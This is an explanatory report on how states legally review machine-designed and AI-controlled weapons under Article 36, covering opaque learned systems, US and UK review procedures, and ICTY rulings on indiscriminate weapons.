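# Legal review of machine-designed weapons that reviewers cannot fully explain

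## What is a weapons review, and what is a machine-designed weapon?

A weapons review is a state's legal assessment of whether its armed forces could lawfully use a new weapon, means or method of warfare. Lawyers also call it an Article 36 review, after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (1977), which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The article requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one to establish whether the Protocol, or other international law that binds the state, would forbid using it "in some or all circumstances". The reviewer who makes this determination for the state may be a lawyer, an official or a committee.

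A reviewer needs to know what the weapon will do. Engineers who build a conventional shell can provide drawings, ballistic data and a reason for each part. A machine-designed weapon is one whose behaviour, hardware or software came largely from an automated process, without engineers specifying it. Its developers may have complete drawings and data but not the reasons for the design.

Treaties ban few weapons by name. Jevglevskaja points out in *International Law and Weapons Review* that abstract, general rules govern most of the weapons states hold. Article 36 makes each government responsible for applying those rules to a particular missile or piece of code.

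### Where the duty came from

The idea is older than the Protocol, though lawyers disagree about how much older. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, a group of states renounced explosive projectiles lighter than 400 grammes. They also reserved the right to come to an understanding about "future improvements which science may effect" in armament once someone had drawn up a precise proposal. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, describes the Declaration in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) as the first international instrument to refer to the legal assessment of emerging military technology. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, goes further and counts it as an early review obligation.

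In the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration, the parties kept open the option of negotiating with one another, but did not oblige any government to examine its own weapons. In *Legal Review of New Weapons*, Jevglevskaja (2017) examined thirteen instruments that predate the 1974–77 diplomatic conference, where states negotiated the Protocol, and found no mechanism resembling Article 36. The conference records indicate that Germany and the United Kingdom were the main states behind the provision, but do not establish why delegates wanted it. Jevglevskaja suggests it may have been modelled on German military rules, in force since 1961, that required weapons development to conform to existing law. The ICRC notes that Sweden and the United States had set up formal review mechanisms by 1974. This evidence suggests that Article 36 grew more out of national practice than out of the St Petersburg Declaration.

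### The three steps of a review

A reviewer first asks whether the duty applies, which depends on whether the item is a weapon, a means or a method of warfare, and whether it is new. The drafters defined none of these terms. Buchan reads "weapon" to mean an instrument that forces can use for attacks, meaning acts of violence against the adversary. Israel's Iron Dome air-defence system is an example. It identifies incoming rockets, predicts whether they will hit populated areas and decides whether to intercept them. Buchan treats the whole of it, including the software, as one weapon system because the chain from detection to firing is unbroken.

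A means of warfare, on the same reading, is equipment that directly affects a force's capacity to attack but is not itself a weapon. Buchan's example is Lavender, an Israeli system that searches data to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets. Human analysts check its suggestions and officers make the final decision, but the system still contributes to targeting. A method of warfare is the general way forces use a weapon or means, such as attacking with swarms of AI-enabled drones.

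Definitions of "means" vary. The Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023) records a common view that the term covers only the weapons or devices of war. The difference matters because the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and a tool like Lavender could fall outside such a review.

A "new" weapon can be one that a state buys off the shelf for the first time, even if the model is old, or an existing weapon that someone has modified so that its function changes. The Lieber Institute gives the example of commercial drones that Ukrainian soldiers rigged to drop grenades. Such a drone is arguably not a weapon when bought, but once a soldier has fitted it to carry a grenade, it arguably becomes part of a weapon system that needs a review.

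If the duty applies, the reviewer looks for a specific rule that bans or restricts this kind of weapon. Treaties and customary law forbid poison, chemical and biological weapons, bullets that expand in the body, and lasers designed to blind people permanently. Only rules that bind the reviewing state count, so reviewers in different states can correctly reach different answers about the same weapon. For example, a party to the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines must reject such a mine, while a state outside the convention may be able to accept it within limits set by other rules.

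No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. States discuss a ban under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that diplomats at the convention's November 2026 review conference in Geneva could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. They agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the legal status of that instrument as unsettled. A reviewer assessing an AI-controlled weapon will therefore often find no specific ban and move on to the general rules.

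Those rules apply to every weapon. The ICRC's list of them includes bans on weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and on weapons intended or expected to cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. For machine-designed weapons, the most important ban is probably the one on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires.

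Other general rules depend on the particular attack. Proportionality, for instance, forbids an attack that commanders can expect to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. A reviewer cannot work that out for battles that have not happened, but can ask whether forces will be able to comply in foreseeable situations. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which soldiers could hardly use against a target among civilians. The reviewer should attach conditions to the approval of such a weapon, and the forces should write these into their operating procedures. Where no treaty or customary rule is relevant, the ICRC advises considering the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, a fallback that lawyers call the Martens clause.

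The reviewer assesses the weapon's normal or expected use, meaning the use the armed forces intend for it. That includes the setting, since the same weapon can pass review for one manner of use and fail for another. The review does not cover misuse. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, states do not have to foresee every abuse, because people can abuse almost any weapon. An accurate rifle remains a lawful weapon even if a soldier commits a crime by turning it on civilians, whereas poison is unlawful in itself.

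This line is hard to apply to machines that make their own classifications. If a targeting system mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier on an ordinary mission, nobody has misused it. The mistake seems to be part of the expected use, and so part of what the reviewer has to assess.

### Who has to hold one

Article 36 binds the parties to the Protocol, of which Jevglevskaja counted 174. The twenty-two states then outside it included the United States, India, Pakistan, Iran, Israel and Turkey. Of these, the United States and Israel are known to review weapons anyway. The US Department of Defense does so as policy, and the US government calls reviews a best practice. Israel told a meeting of states in 2016 that reviews were the best instrument for keeping its weapons lawful, but noted that Article 36 did not bind it.

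Customary law might require even states outside the treaty to review their weapons. It consists of rules that bind states generally, with or without a treaty, because states widely follow them in the belief that the law requires it. The ICRC considers that the duty to review arguably falls on every state, because no state may use illegal weapons and a state that takes this seriously has to check. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) similarly argues that Article 36 only wrote down an existing customary duty to carry out one's obligations in good faith.

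Another argument that Article 36 is customary law relies on the number of states that have joined the treaty. International courts have sometimes treated very wide membership of a treaty as evidence of a parallel custom, and the inference is stronger when successive treaties contain the same rule. Buchan sets out this argument, with St Petersburg as the earlier treaty, but identifies two problems. Fewer than twenty states are known to hold reviews, so most parties probably do not follow the supposed custom. The conduct of states outside the treaty should also weigh heavily, and the United States, which is not a party, has said outright that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. If Jevglevskaja is right that nothing before 1977 resembled the article, the argument from successive treaties also fails.

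Buchan proposes a narrower duty. Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions obliges states to "respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law, and customary law imposes the same obligation. Buchan infers that a state must check a weapon before fielding it. Article 36 demands more, since its duty starts when a state first studies a weapon and extends to all the international law that binds the state. The Lieber Institute reports that some writers who find a customary duty to review also describe it as narrower than Article 36. The narrower duty is easier to defend because it follows from a rule that states already accept, while a customary duty as broad as Article 36 would need state practice that mostly does not exist.

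### How a learned system gets its behaviour

Programmers write most software as a list of instructions, but a learned system gets its behaviour from data. Suppose engineers want a program that can distinguish tanks from buses in aerial photographs. They collect many thousands of pictures, label each one "tank" or "bus", and set up a neural network. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the network's answers are useless at first.

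The computer then runs a picture through the network and measures how far the answer is from the label. For each weight, it calculates whether a slight increase or decrease would have made the error smaller, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After millions of rounds of this training, the answers are mostly right. The engineers chose the pictures, the size of the network and the measure of error, but nobody chose the weights.

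Anyone who has the file can read those weights and repeat every multiplication, but this doesn't explain the answer. Whatever the network has learned about tanks is spread over millions or billions of numbers, few of which mean anything alone. It may have learned to recognize gun barrels, or the muddy ground on which most of the photographed tanks happened to stand. Either would produce the same answers on those photographs, so the engineers cannot tell from a high score which one the network has learned.

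People call such a system a black box, or opaque, because they can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Buchan worries that, without a sound technical explanation, a weapon with an excellent record of telling combatants from civilians may owe that record to "more luck than judgement". Incomplete, artificial or biased training data make the problem worse, since the system may behave unexpectedly in surroundings that the data left out. Some systems also keep learning after forces field them, and can then acquire behaviour that no earlier test could have caught. Continued learning is a design choice, and engineers can instead freeze the weights when training ends so that the system does not change after testing.

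### Control, hardware and software

AI can enter a weapon's history at different points, and what the reviewer has to examine changes with them.

In the most familiar case, AI controls the weapon. A learned system runs during the attack and affects what the weapon does, for example by recognising targets or steering towards them. Much of the public debate concerns autonomous weapon systems, but autonomy and opacity are separate properties. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, show that the widely shared definition, which the US Department of Defense also uses, covers purely mechanical devices as well as the most sophisticated AI. A landmine qualifies, although engineers can explain every part of it. A learned system that only recommends targets to an officer may be opaque without being autonomous.

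The ICRC (2026) reports that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It also reports that states are loosening the limits on where and against what they use them, while bringing AI into targeting. Opacity matters more as those limits loosen, because an error near civilians does more harm than an error at sea.

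AI can also design weapons that contain no AI themselves. For example, a program might simulate thousands of shapes for a warhead casing, keep the best performers, alter them slightly and test them again. The finished warhead need not even contain a computer, and technicians can test-fire as many copies as their budget allows. But they may not know why the odd shape works so well, or have a good idea of when it would stop working.

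AI can also write a weapon's software. A language model, a learned system that produces text and code, might write a missile's guidance program or a tool for attacking computer networks. The network attack tool can itself be a weapon, and *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, from the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, places new cyber capabilities under the review duty from the early stages of study. Conventional code written by a language model is still a fixed set of instructions, not a neural network, and a programmer can read it line by line. But the code may be very long and have no human author who remembers what a strange passage is for.

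A single drone could have an airframe designed by an optimisation program, flight code written by a language model and a learned target recogniser. Its reviewer would need different evidence about each part, because flight code that is free of faults is no evidence that the recogniser works.

### Predictable, reliable, explainable

Discussions of opaque weapons rely on three terms that people easily confuse. Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do in given conditions. Reliability is how often the system performs its intended function correctly in stated conditions. Explainability is how far people can give a true account of why a system produced an output or why a design works.

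A claim that a weapon is predictable needs to specify whether it concerns the next shot or the average over many. For example, textbook mechanics explains how a tossed coin moves, but the result of a single toss is hard to predict because it depends on tiny differences in the flick of the thumb. Over ten thousand tosses, however, about half will come up heads.

Doctors can often predict what a medicine will do without being able to explain why. They prescribed aspirin for headaches for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed, in 1971, how it works. Being able to explain a weapon also doesn't make it reliable. If damp corrodes a spring in a shell's fuze, the device that sets off the explosive, engineers may understand the defect completely while one shell in five still fails to explode.

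These distinctions affect what a rule for opaque weapons should require. The United Nations and the ICRC want a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes these as weapons whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force. That wording would seem to allow a weapon that behaves as predicted for reasons nobody knows. Buchan would go further and have technical experts satisfy the reviewer that a system is explainable as well as predictable and secure. Whether existing law already requires an explanation is a separate question.

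The tank recogniser shows why someone might want an explanation. A network that had learned to detect mud instead of tanks could correctly classify 99 out of 100 photographs like those in its training set, and give the same answers every time an engineer repeated the test. It would be reliable and predictable in the stated conditions, but would miss a tank on a paved road.

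## How do states carry out reviews?

Article 36 leaves each state to decide who examines a weapon, how early, and what evidence they see. If a defence ministry is about to buy a tank recogniser that has actually learned to detect mud, whether anyone notices before soldiers rely on it depends on these choices. Few of the states known to hold reviews have published their procedures in any detail, though the United States and the United Kingdom have published more than most.

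### The ICRC's model procedure

The ICRC's 2006 guide, which no state has to follow, is the closest thing to a common template. A state can give the review to a single official or to a committee, but the guide advises the reviewer to consult military, medical, technical and environmental experts as well as lawyers. The review should start while the weapon is still being designed and continue through development and purchase, so that the state finds any legal problem before it has put years of work into the weapon. A state that buys a weapon from abroad has to make its own assessment rather than rely on the seller's.

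The guide also lists the facts a reviewer should collect, including a technical description of the weapon, medical data on the injuries it causes, and data on its performance. To assess performance, which includes predictability and reliability, the reviewer considers how accurate and reliable the targeting mechanism is, how large an area the weapon covers, and whether users can limit its foreseeable effects to the target.

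Failure rates are among the figures the guide suggests. Engineers can measure an artillery shell's failure rate by firing a thousand rounds and counting the duds. The tank recogniser has no single failure rate, because it might miss one tank in a hundred on muddy ground and nearly all of them on a paved road. A reviewer who follows the guide would need to identify each kind of terrain where the army expects to fight, including paved roads, and get a separate figure for each.

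### The law-of-war review in the United States

The US Department of Defense runs two separate reviews. Military lawyers check whether each new weapon, such as a rifle or a drone, is lawful. Senior officials decide, as a matter of policy, whether the department should develop and field certain autonomous weapons.

The U.S. Department of Defense has required legal review of weapons since 1974 and now does so under Directive 5000.01, its general rules for acquiring weapons. The department quoted a 2003 version of the directive in a reply to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Under that version, "an attorney authorized to conduct such legal reviews" examines the intended acquisition. The military services have their own rules for carrying out the reviews. Under a 1979 Army regulation, for example, weapons go to the Judge Advocate General, the Army's most senior lawyer, for review.

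Under the department's *Law of War Manual*, the lawyers ask whether the weapon's intended use is calculated to cause superfluous injury, whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate, and whether it belongs to a class that the law specifically prohibits. Predictability matters most to the second question, because a lawyer who doesn't know what a weapon tends to hit can hardly judge whether soldiers can direct it at a military target. The manual sets no minimum accuracy, so the lawyer has to judge how much uncertainty is acceptable.

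Only the lawyers' review covers all machine-designed weapons. A warhead with no computer in it is not an autonomous weapon, even if an optimisation program generated its shape, so the autonomy policy would not require the senior officials to review it.

### The senior review of autonomous weapons

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued that policy in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The U.S. Department of Defense rewrote it in January 2023 as *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A missile that an operator sends after a particular formation of enemy tanks is semi-autonomous, but one that searches a valley for any tank of a certain model is autonomous,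 because a model of tank does not count as a specific group.

Three US officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, which begins once the technology is mature and engineers have settled on a preliminary design. They are the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports the officials at both stages.

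Before development, the officials mostly examine designs and plans. They verify that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also finish an attack within the time and area its commander intends, or else stop the attack or request the operator's input. The officials also need to see a testing plan and a preliminary legal review. With a learned system, this early check is limited because the developers may not yet have trained the final network whose behaviour the lawyers want to assess.

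Before the weapon is fielded, the officials need test results on its performance and reliability under realistic conditions, and lawyers must have completed the full legal review. The department must also have a way to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, the data it receives and how forces use it. Moving the tank recogniser from farmland to a city would be such a change.

The U.S. Department of Defense describes realistic testing as involving "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers also have to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's autonomy software on new data. An enemy who noticed that the recogniser missed tanks on paved roads would park tanks there, so testers who play the enemy have a fair chance of finding the flaw. They would need time to experiment, though, because a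 short trial on a muddy training ground would not reveal it.

The amount of testing needed depends on how much harm an error could do. The directive is mainly meant to prevent "unintended engagement", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The department has to reduce the probability and consequences of such errors to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive does not set a figure for those levels, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Without such a threshold, two sets of officials could both follow the rules and still reach different decisions from the same trial data.

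The following weapons do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, under an operator's supervision, by engaging objects such as incoming missiles;
- autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again under supervision and only by engaging objects;
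- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming.

Mines, unguided munitions and cyber capabilities fall outside the directive altogether, although the lawyers' review can still apply to them.

These exemptions depend on how forces use a weapon, not on how well anyone understands it. An opaque network that tracks and identifies targets for an officer to choose from needs no senior approval, but a machine that attacks people on its own does, even if it runs on a dozen rules that anyone could read. The directive's testing requirements apply to both.

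The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* covers notification of these waivers and also contains provisions on legal reviews of lethal autonomous weapons.

The list of requirements is public, but outsiders cannot see how strictly officials apply it. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. The department was still sharing little almost three years later, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

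### The 2026 order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered an update to the directive. The defense secretary, whom the administration now also calls the secretary of war, had 90 days to issue it. The department must then review the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the yearly review is meant to keep pace with AI's rapidly evolving capabilities.

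The deadline passed on 3 September. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treated the update as still pending in late July. Searches of news and the web on 6 December 2026 found no revised text or credible report of one. The department may have issued an update without publicising it, so it is unclear whether the 2023 rules still apply unchanged.

The memorandum suggests what an update might emphasise. Its main aim is to speed up the adoption of AI, and it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". It also requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines a robust system as one that maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions. That is a demanding standard for a learned system, and the tank recogniser would not meet it because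 it would fail on paved roads.

Two of the memorandum's other provisions could affect the evidence that reviewers get. The department and the intelligence agencies had 120 days to send the White House standard methods for testing national security AI. The government must also prevent companies from materially modifying AI systems that forces depend on without its knowledge and approval. If a supplier updated a network after its trials without the government knowing, the legal review would rest on tests of a different system.

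Politicians and officials disagree about how much is at stake in the revision. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Ruben Gallego said he feared the department would move too fast and take people out of decisions to kill. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less concerned because he trusts the military to prioritise reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should put the central role of human judgement into law.

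A defence official also told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This seems to conflict with the directive's 2023 text, which allows the department to approve weapons that choose and attack targets on their own. A commander might exercise the judgement the directive requires by deciding when and where to launch the weapon, without approving each target.

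Congress may limit how far the department can rewrite its own rules. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would turn the existing review process into law, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports. The draft sets testing criteria and would require weapons to record "target selection data and logic". It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Reviewers could learn more about an opaque weapon from these records than from a single round of trials before fielding.

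The bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions. But the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. More thorough testing seems unlikely if the office overseeing it loses most of its money.

### The United Kingdom

A few military lawyers carry out British reviews. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews*, released in March 2016, they work in the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a think tank inside the ministry. The navy, army and air force each supply one lawyer, usually for three years. The centre is independent of the three services' chains of command, so none of the lawyers works under the service that wants the weapon. The ministry's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) web page lists no later update,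 and some details may have changed since.

The lawyers review a weapon when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular weapon, and when the finished equipment enters service. In an emergency they can give advice orally and write it up later. They also review equipment that an ally has already approved, since states with the same legal obligations may interpret them differently.

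The UK Ministry of Defence reviews a wider range of equipment than the US Department of Defense. Its list includes laser designators, data links and software that processes target data. A tool like Lavender, which American lawyers might never review, would probably need a review in Britain even if an officer made every decision to fire.

The lawyers ask for every relevant document as soon as it is available, including trial results, live-firing data and computer models. They list this material in footnotes so that later readers can see what each conclusion rests on. The lead lawyer sends a draft to the team buying the weapon, mainly so that the team can confirm that the lawyer's technical understanding is "correct and complete". Two lawyers have to sign the final advice, which may limit how forces can use the weapon. If an item such as a new radio needs no review, the lawyers record that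 decision in a "non-review".

The buying team's check is a sensible precaution when engineers understand the weapon and the lawyer might not, but it is less useful for an opaque system. The team could confirm that the lawyer has correctly described the recogniser's training photographs, test scores and intended use. But the team may not know which features of a photograph the network responds to, in which case the lawyer would understand the system as well as its engineers do and still not know about the mud.

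The UK Ministry of Defence has since added rules for AI in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936 V1.1, 2024). A later ministry report calls it the principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. JSP 936 requires military AI to comply with national and international law and with five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

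JSP 936 does not replace the weapons review. It applies to military AI in general, including a program that schedules lorry repairs, which needs no Article 36 review. An ordinary artillery shell needs the review but contains no AI, so JSP 936 does not apply to it. The tank recogniser would have to meet JSP 936's requirements and undergo the review, and the lawyers could then draw on the safety and assurance work that JSP 936 calls for as well as trial results.

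### Committees and whole-life control

Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden each give the review to a committee. A committee can include an engineer and a doctor as well as a lawyer, which may help when a weapon is hard to understand, especially if they ask different questions about the same test results.

SIPRI (2017) describes how Belgium's commission handles a weapon that is lawful in some situations but not in others. The laws of war ban expanding bullets, for example, but many police forces use them because they are less likely to pass through a suspect and hit a bystander. The commission considers only the weapon's normal and foreseen use. If it finds that the law prohibits a particular use, it says so in its advice and recommends that the armed forces publish doctrine and train soldiers accordingly. Belgium archives the reviews, which are not classified, but access is limited.

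The same approach could suit a learned system that works well only in some places. A commission might approve the recogniser for open farmland and prohibit its use in towns. This restriction would protect civilians only if tests had shown where the system fails and soldiers could tell when they were leaving the approved area.

Australia has put more emphasis on control throughout a weapon's life. In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, its government described legal review as one part of a "system of control" that also includes design, testing, training and the orders under which forces use a weapon. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, offers draft procedures for individual units because formal doctrine does not yet provide them. The essay also compares the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" with Britain's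 "appropriate human oversight". Both standards concern what people do with a weapon and do not require them to know why it works.

### Do any of the procedures require an explanation?

None of these procedures clearly makes approval depend on an explanation of why a learned system produces its outputs. Directive 3000.09 comes closest, requiring designers to choose technology and data that are "explainable by relevant personnel", who must also be able to inspect and audit them. But the U.S. Department of Defense does not define "explainable". An engineer might meet the requirement by describing how the team trained the network and on which photographs. On a stricter reading, the engineer would have to show why the network classified a particular object as a tank. The requirement depends on the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so the stricter reading is more plausible for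 a weapon that could kill civilians.

The lists of what senior officials must verify before development and before fielding refer to the department's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for staff to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology". The lists do not use the word "explainable". The officials also check that operators can understand what the weapon does and its limits, but an operator can know that a recogniser performs badly at night without knowing why. The officials could therefore probably approve the tank recogniser based on good records, trained operators and convincing trials, even if nobody knew that it was detecting mud.

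An update that follows NSPM-11 might weaken the requirement further, because the memorandum does not include explainability among its four qualities. However, it does not order the department to drop explainability.

Britain's principle of understanding is similarly flexible. The ministry's 2022 policy on AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, states that some learned systems are difficult to explain fully. It allows an audit of either the system or its outputs, provided the audit satisfies the people accountable for the system. Under this policy, evidence of what a system does, gathered by auditing its outputs, can therefore take the place of an explanation.

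| Procedure | Who reviews | When | Evidence of behaviour | Possible results | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC guide | An official or a committee | From early design to purchase | Accuracy, reliability, failure rates, area of effect | Approval, conditions or rejection | Technical description only |
| US law-of-war review | Military or department lawyers | Before acquisition | Whatever shows if the weapon is indiscriminate | Lawful, lawful with limits, or unlawful | No stated requirement |
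| US senior review (2023 text) | Three senior officials | Before development and before fielding | Realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Approval or refusal; waiver if urgent | "Explainable" technology, undefined |
| UK weapons review | Two military lawyers sign | Two funding decisions and entry into service | Trials, live firing, computer models | Advice, with limits if needed, or a "non-review" | Buying team checks the lawyer's understanding |

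## Does the law require an explanation or only foreseeable effects?

The American and British procedures do not clearly require an explanation, but the law that reviewers apply might. That law concerns what a weapon does to people and objects, and none of its general rules mentions why a weapon works. Lawyers who want an explanation mostly argue that nobody can foresee the effects of an opaque system without one.

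### What the rules ask about a weapon

The ban on superfluous injury protects enemy fighters from suffering that serves no military purpose. Reviewers apply it mainly by examining medical evidence about wounds, which depend on the warhead or bullet and not on the software that aimed it. If a standard anti-tank missile used tank-recognition software that reviewers could not explain, it would therefore raise no new question under this rule.

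The software matters more if the weapon is lawful only against some kinds of target. In Buchan's view, for example, the ban on superfluous injury rules out using incendiary weapons against people but not against objects, so a reviewer should restrict an autonomous incendiary weapon to structures and vehicles with nobody inside. The restriction is only useful if the system can tell an empty truck from an occupied one.

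Article 51 of the Protocol prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which are liable to hit soldiers and civilians alike. They include attacks not aimed at a specific military objective and any attack with a weapon that is indiscriminate by nature. The reviewer has to decide whether the weapon itself would lead to such attacks in normal use. The article sets no maximum error, either in metres or as a share of wrong targets.

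Distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to each attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Buchan describes a soldier who fires blindly into a wood because she hears rustling, which is probably an indiscriminate attack. If she is crossing enemy territory and has intelligence that the enemy plans to attack from that wood, firing at the noise is probably lawful. Proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm. Even when an attack meets that rule, the rule on precautions requires commanders to do everything feasible to reduce the harm, for instance by waiting until fewer civilians are nearby.

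Commanders normally apply these three rules because they know the circumstances in which a weapon will be used, which a lawyer reviewing a rifle cannot know in advance.

### When the weapon selects the target

Suppose a commander launches a munition that spends half an hour searching a valley for tanks. The commander can study the valley beforehand but will not see the vehicle that the munition attacks. Whether it hits a tank or a school bus depends on how its recogniser classifies the camera's images. Engineers set that behaviour when they trained the network, and a commander in the field cannot examine it. The legal review is probably the only time a lawyer could.

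The legal duties still belong to people. The commander has to judge whether the expected civilian harm across the whole valley would be excessive, and can only do so with some idea of how often the recogniser makes mistakes in similar places. The lawyers Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja write in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that reviews have traditionally centred on the rules about weapons themselves, but that they expect distinction, proportionality and precautions to become relevant too with military AI.

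Buchan imagines an uncrewed vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects its own targets. In tests it distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately when it moves slowly over stable ground in good weather, but does much worse at speed, on rough ground or in the rain. The reviewer could turn these results into a checklist for commanders, who would then know when the vehicle can comply with the rule of distinction.

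The rules can also apply in the review of a system that leaves the decision to people. After the Israeli army marks people for attack, its Where's Daddy? system tracks them to their homes, and human operators decide whether to strike. Buchan argues that the tool's purpose creates a clear risk to families and neighbours, so the reviewer should require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack.

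The Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, with a similar rule for objects such as houses and schools. Engineers might try to apply these rules by raising the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, that a recogniser must give an object before the weapon attacks it. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 should make the weapon hit fewer wrong targets and miss more real ones. But this works only if the score falls when the recogniser is likely to be wrong. A recogniser that had learned to detect mud might give 0.99 to a school bus in a muddy field, and the higher threshold would not prevent the attack.

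### The rockets that hit Zagreb

On 2 and 3 May 1995, rockets hit Zagreb, the capital of Croatia. Milan Martić, the president of a self-proclaimed Serb state inside Croatia, had ordered the attacks in retaliation for a Croatian offensive. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, later tried him for these and other crimes. In its trial judgement, the ICTY (2007) found that the rockets had killed seven people and injured at least 214.

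The weapon was the M-87 Orkan, an unguided rocket that armies mainly use against soldiers and armoured vehicles. Each rocket in these attacks carried 288 bomblets, and each bomblet contained 420 pellets. The rocket released the bomblets 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground, and they landed across about two hectares.

The rocket could also miss the intended release point, and the error grew with the range. The crews fired from 47 to 51 kilometres away, around the weapon's maximum range of 50 kilometres. Jožef Poje, an expert witness, used the Orkan's firing tables to calculate the error at 49 kilometres. The result was an ellipse that extended 972 metres from its centre along one axis and 1,032 metres along the other, covering just over three square kilometres. The Ministry of Defence complex, one of the supposed targets, measured 300 by 400 metres, about a twenty-fifth of that area.

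The trial judges concluded that the Orkan, "by virtue of its characteristics and the firing range in this specific instance", could not hit specific targets. Zagreb contained military targets, but the judges considered this irrelevant because the rockets could not reliably hit them.

On appeal, Martić argued that the Orkan was precise even at its maximum range. He cited a memorandum by UN military observers that gave a typical error of 180 by 165 metres. The ICTY's appeals judges (2008) gave this figure little weight because the memorandum gave no details of how it was calculated, and because the error depends on the range. They added that even an error of that size would hardly make the trial judges' finding unreasonable.

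Measured inaccuracy, with a clear account of where the numbers came from, was enough for the judges to decide that the rockets could not hit specific targets. They never asked why the rockets scattered. This supports the view that the law is concerned with effects. However, a reviewer has to decide before a weapon has been used in combat. The tribunal was judging a past attack, and part of the case was whether Martić knew what the rockets would do.

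The judgements also set no general limit on inaccuracy. The trial judges called the Orkan an indiscriminate weapon, but they relied on the range at which the crews fired it, and the appeals judges referred to "the circumstances of the case". At a shorter range the rockets would have scattered less, and a court might have reached a different conclusion.

The outcome of a later case at the tribunal depended on where such a number came from. Trial judges had used 200 metres as the range of error for Croatian artillery fired at four towns, and treated shells that landed further than that from a military target as evidence of unlawful attacks. The ICRC's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač* records that General Ante Gotovina appealed, challenging their reasoning about the range of error. In 2012 the appeals judges agreed that the trial judges had not tied the 200 metres to any evidence,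 and a majority acquitted him.

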